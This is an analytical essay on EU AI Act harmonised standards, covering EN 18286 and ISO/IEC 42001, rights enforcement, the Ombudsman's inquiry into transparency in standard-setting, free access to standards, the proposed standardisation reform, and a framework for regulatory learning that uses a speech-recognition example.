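In 2024 Hernandez and colleagues called ISO/IEC 42001, together with related SC 42 standards, a "strong candidate" for adoption under the Act. They reasoned that auditors can certify organisations against it under an existing ISO framework, which resembles the Act's own system of conformity assessment. NSAI had expected much the same a year earlier. JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, a quality management standard that CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* on 30 July 2026.

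The Commission has since given EN 18286 legal effect, so it now carries the presumption of conformity. According to the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

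The main obstacle for ISO/IEC 42001 was Article 17 of the Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. The British standards body BSI (2026) compared the two in a webinar:

| What Article 17 needs | What ISO/IEC 42001 supplies |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the organisation's processes, with optional controls |
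| Systems and procedures for managing data | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

The optional controls are a problem because an organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can leave some of them out if it justifies the choice, and Article 17 doesn't allow this. ISO/IEC 42001 also focuses on how an organisation manages AI in general, while the Act gives providers duties for each high-risk system and towards public authorities. If the recruitment firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and finds that its software has been rejecting women unlawfully, its management system should lead it to investigate and correct the fault. Under the Act, it may also have to report a serious incident to the authorities.

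JTC 21 also had to deal with the difference in vocabulary. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft, has separate sections for management system terms and terms relating to the AI Act. TAIR was meant to find this kind of problem, although there is no record that the committee used TAIR.

TAIR might also have revealed that ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit. The 118 requirements came from articles that included the draft Article 17, so a full comparison would probably have exposed the missing duties towards authorities. But the published work drew on ISO's general template for management systems, and its forecast was based on the type of standard that ISO/IEC 42001 is. The mistaken forecast is therefore weak evidence against the method.

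The 2026 paper by Golpayegani and colleagues is out of date on the same point. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the "strong contenders for harmonisation" and describes the harmonised standards as unpublished, although EN 18286 had come out in July. ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful for other purposes. BSI, which sells certification as well as standards, presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 for providers under the Act, not a replacement, so a company that sells AI in Europe and elsewhere may use both.

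## Where harmonised standards leave the AI Act uncertain

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, covers how a provider organises its quality management, but a company that makes speech recognition software still has to work out how many errors are acceptable. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue that standards will leave many such questions open and raise some new ones. They want regulators to treat the Act's early years as a time for learning.

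They trace the uncertainty to two features of the law. The Act extends the EU's product safety system to protect fundamental rights. It also sets the same requirements for AI in every sector (horizontal rules), while the authorities that enforce product law mostly work on one sector each (vertical enforcement).

In 2024, Hernandez and colleagues gave the example of speech recognition software, which may understand a sentence in one accent and mishear it in another. The acceptable level of risk may differ between ambulance dispatch and the assessment of primary school pupils. In dispatch, a misheard address can delay an ambulance, although a human operator may catch the mistake. In a school, the software might give a fluent reader a low mark without anyone noticing. A horizontal standard can require both providers to measure errors separately for each accent, but it can't easily set one limit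 that suits both.

### Which rights people can enforce

A pupil who gets a low mark because of their accent may have suffered discrimination. Whether the pupil can rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights depends partly on who runs the school. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A claim against a private body, such as a private school, requires a Charter right with direct effect, meaning one that individuals can rely on without further legislation.

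Lewis and colleagues count only four Charter provisions for which the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on direct effect. The court found that the provisions on non-discrimination, limits on working time, and the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial have direct effect, but that workers' right to information and consultation does not. The Act's preamble names 17 rights, so the court has yet to settle whether many of them have direct effect.

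The gap is narrower than these numbers suggest, because more specific laws put many Charter rights into practice. For example, the EU's data protection law and national laws against discrimination at work bind private companies.

It is also unclear how market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products after sale, will handle rights. Under the Act they can demand a provider's documentation and code, order corrections, impose fines and take a system off the market. But an authority used to testing machinery may have little experience of judging whether software discriminates.

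### Coordination between authorities

Under existing product law, the national authorities for each sector meet in an EU-wide group to keep their decisions consistent. In 2025 Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether each of the Act's listed areas, such as education, would get a similar group or whether all of them would be coordinated through the countries' main AI authorities. Ireland had not yet named its main AI authority. Ten Irish agencies and departments shared the surveillance role for the 20 product laws that the Act covers, and nine other bodies protected fundamental rights.

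The EU-level bodies now meet regularly. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November 2026 under Ireland's presidency of the EU Council (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Two days earlier, the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society can give their views, met for the second time (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). The forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Authorities can compare cases at the Board, but meeting regularly does not by itself determine which authority acts first when the same fault appears in several sectors.

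### Who writes the standards

Writing a standard takes years of technical meetings. Large multinationals can pay teams of experts to attend, while small firms, academics and civil society groups struggle to keep up. Lewis and colleagues feared that JTC 21's standards might therefore favour the large companies the Act is supposed to regulate. Adopting SC 42's international standards may further reduce the influence of weaker European groups.

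In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

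The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. One such choice is how much error to allow when software recognises accented speech.

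In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission disputed that industry dominates the work. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU also helps fund four such organisations' standards work in all fields, with average annual grants ranging from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for SBS.

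The leadership posts are good evidence that smaller interests have a real role. The questionnaire is weaker evidence. Its results are behind a login, and the Commission gives no response rate and has no official figures of its own. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since one company expert who works full-time on a draft may shape it more than several volunteers.

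### The dispute over secrecy

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies taking part. When participants use information from meetings, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else took part or whom those people work for, unless those people agree or the official minutes include it. These rules help explain why outsiders cannot trace what Lewis, Golpayegani or anyone else contributed to the European drafts.

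CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and JTC 21 has a website. The ETUC also publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers and is reviewed by JTC 21's inclusiveness group.

The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee needs their expertise. This is a good reason to let company experts take part, but it does not justify hiding who employs them. On disclosing the committee's membership, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That effect would probably be small, because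 they sell standards and could still do so if the members were known.

The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided this question.

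Anjinho's decision of 25 November found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions, which it does not have to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

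### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards, so a person affected by a harmonised standard might have to buy it to find out what it requires. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this by asking the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021, according to *When the technical meets the political*, an article on the case. On 5 March 2024, the higher Court of Justice overturned that ruling in Case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

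ISO and IEC responded by bringing case T-631/24, which Lewis and colleagues describe as an attempt to annul the 2024 judgment. But the "T" marks a case before the General Court, which cannot annul a judgment of the Court of Justice. The case presumably challenges how the Commission applies the judgment. The Commission and the Ombudsman both still relied on the 2024 judgment in early 2026, and neither mentioned a ruling in T-631/24.

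The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard, but only once the Official Journal has published its reference. On that reading, the judgment began to apply to EN 18286 in October 2026 but still doesn't apply to drafts of the other AI standards. Free access would help small firms and people who want to challenge a system. But if it cuts sales, standards bodies will need money from other sources, such as their members or the public.

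### Law, ethics and sector standards

The standards bodies' rules keep legal compliance out of a standard's main text and leave it to the annex, to avoid creating barriers to trade. Lewis and colleagues argue that this separation and doubts about the democratic legitimacy of standards committees confine ethics to reports that set no requirements, such as SC 42's TR 24368. JTC 21's standard for AI ethicists is a later, partial exception.

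Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law, which makes the gap hard to close. If JTC 21 set a maximum difference in error rates between accents, anyone could verify whether a product met it, but the committee would come close to deciding what the Act means by an appropriate level of accuracy. If it left the number to each provider, it would avoid interpreting the Act but give providers a good deal of discretion.

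Horizontal standards must also be compatible with standards for particular sectors. ISO's common template helps a company combine its management systems for, say, AI and information security, but it does not guarantee that committees working at different times use the same concepts or compatible controls. The Commission originally asked JTC 21 only for horizontal standards, while other committees handle medical devices. A joint committee could reconcile the two kinds of standard, but it would be slow because two sets of members would have to agree.

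The Commission replaced its standards request in 2025, after the Act became law, and again organised it around the Act's general requirements. The postponement of the rules for AI in regulated products gives the committees more time. They may need it, because in a February 2025 review the Commission found problems even with how the horizontal drafts fitted together.

### Late standards and the plan to speed them up

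About a dozen officials took part in that review, which covered every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They also found problems with the drafts' scope and level of technical detail. The Commission hopes that finding such faults early will prevent rejections at the final check, which were common when it relied on outside consultants. Its own staff will do that check for the AI standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also said it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays.

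If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. These would be free to read and written by an accountable public body, but they would lack the industry consensus behind a standard, and the Commission would have to supply or find the technical expertise. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

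On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform standard-setting in every field. The proposal would replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply. Other standards organisations could contribute, which might give a larger role to bodies such as W3C, where Lewis did much of his earlier work. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

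The reform also aims to give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups support the reform's goals but want stronger representation than it offers.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the current AI standards. Even the new target would have missed the Act's original timetable, since four years from the Commission's request of May 2023 is May 2027, nine months after the rules for the listed high-risk uses were first due to apply. Lawmakers had allowed too little time for standards on a subject this new.

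### Learning from one case to the next

Lewis and colleagues do not try to resolve these uncertainties themselves. They propose a map of where regulatory learning, the process of finding out how the law works and revising it, should happen. The map has three axes:

- The type of AI system, such as a prohibited system, a high-risk system in a listed use or a general-purpose model.
- The protection at stake, which may be health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment.
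- The learning activity, from training one person to revising the rules.

The authors divide the learning activities into four levels. The ambulance software could involve all of them:

| Level | Who learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Staff of companies and authorities | A dispatcher learns when to doubt a transcript |
| Organisational | Companies that supply or use AI, before they deal with an authority | The provider tests its software on several accents |
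| Enforcement | Companies and authorities | An authority investigates a complaint |
| Meta-learning | Bodies that write or revise rules | JTC 21 changes a standard |

Affected people appear throughout the map, but the Act gives them few formal powers. They can complain to an authority or ask for an explanation of an AI decision, and the Act protects whistle-blowers.

Suppose callers with one regional accent complain that ambulances reach them late. Under the proposal, the case might develop like this:

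1. The market surveillance authority demands the provider's test results. The overall error rate is low, but the provider never measured accents separately. New tests show that the software often mishears this group, and the authority orders a correction.
2. The authority publishes the case in a shared, machine-readable format. The record shows the type of system, the protections at stake (health and non-discrimination), the test and the correction. Confidential details go into a "data space" with controlled access.
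3. Another authority, which oversees school assessment software, searches for speech recognition and finds the record. It checks its own products and discovers the same fault.
4. The AI Board discusses the pattern, and JTC 21 drafts a revised standard that requires separate results for each accent. The draft goes through public comment and a vote.
5. The Commission checks the new version and publishes its reference. Providers that want the presumption of conformity must now test for accents, though each sector still has to decide how large a difference it can accept.

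The search in step 3 might take minutes, but revising the standard could take years. A quicker remedy is for the European Parliament or a member state to formally object to the standard already in force, after which the Commission can restrict or withdraw its reference. This would end the presumption of conformity for a bad test, but it would not give providers a better test.

The format for such records would build on the web standards behind the EU's open data portal, which combines catalogues from the member states. The authors also point to an EU ontology for public procurement, which lets different authorities exchange data about contracts. They suggest a common catalogue of decisions on AI and fundamental rights, which courts and data protection authorities now publish separately.

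### Would it work, and who would pay?

The paper reports no trial of the framework and does not predict which rules will change, which makes the framework hard to prove wrong. The difficulty is clear in its table of information flows, which pairs 23 ways of making or revising rules, including harmonised standards and the Act itself, with 14 organisational and enforcement activities. Nearly every pair has a link, and most links run both ways. That supports the case for a shared format, but the table would give an authority with a small staff little help in deciding what to share first.

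Parts of the proposal can be tested, though. Two officials could separately classify the same past cases to see whether they agree. Some regulatory sandboxes could publish reports in the shared format while others publish ordinary ones, and researchers could compare how often other authorities use each kind. The sandboxes are due four months before the rules for the listed high-risk uses start to apply, so they could supply evidence sooner than enforcement cases.

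Such trials should also check whether poor data exchange is the main obstacle. The researchers specialise in machine-readable vocabularies and cite their own as a successful example, so it is unsurprising that they recommend more of them. The main obstacle might instead be that authorities lack staff, or that companies refuse to share information about failures that could help competitors or people suing them, and a better format would do little about either problem.

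Lewis and colleagues call a shared framework "an investment in the regulation", but they give no budget and do not say who should pay for it. Authorities would have to write up their cases, and someone would have to maintain the vocabulary and check the records. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that national governments may prefer to fund sandboxes that help their own industries. The Commission is more likely to pay, since it already funds data portals and the groups that represent small firms and consumers in standards work. It could start with a few authorities and one type of system, such as speech recognition, before paying for a database that covers the whole Act.
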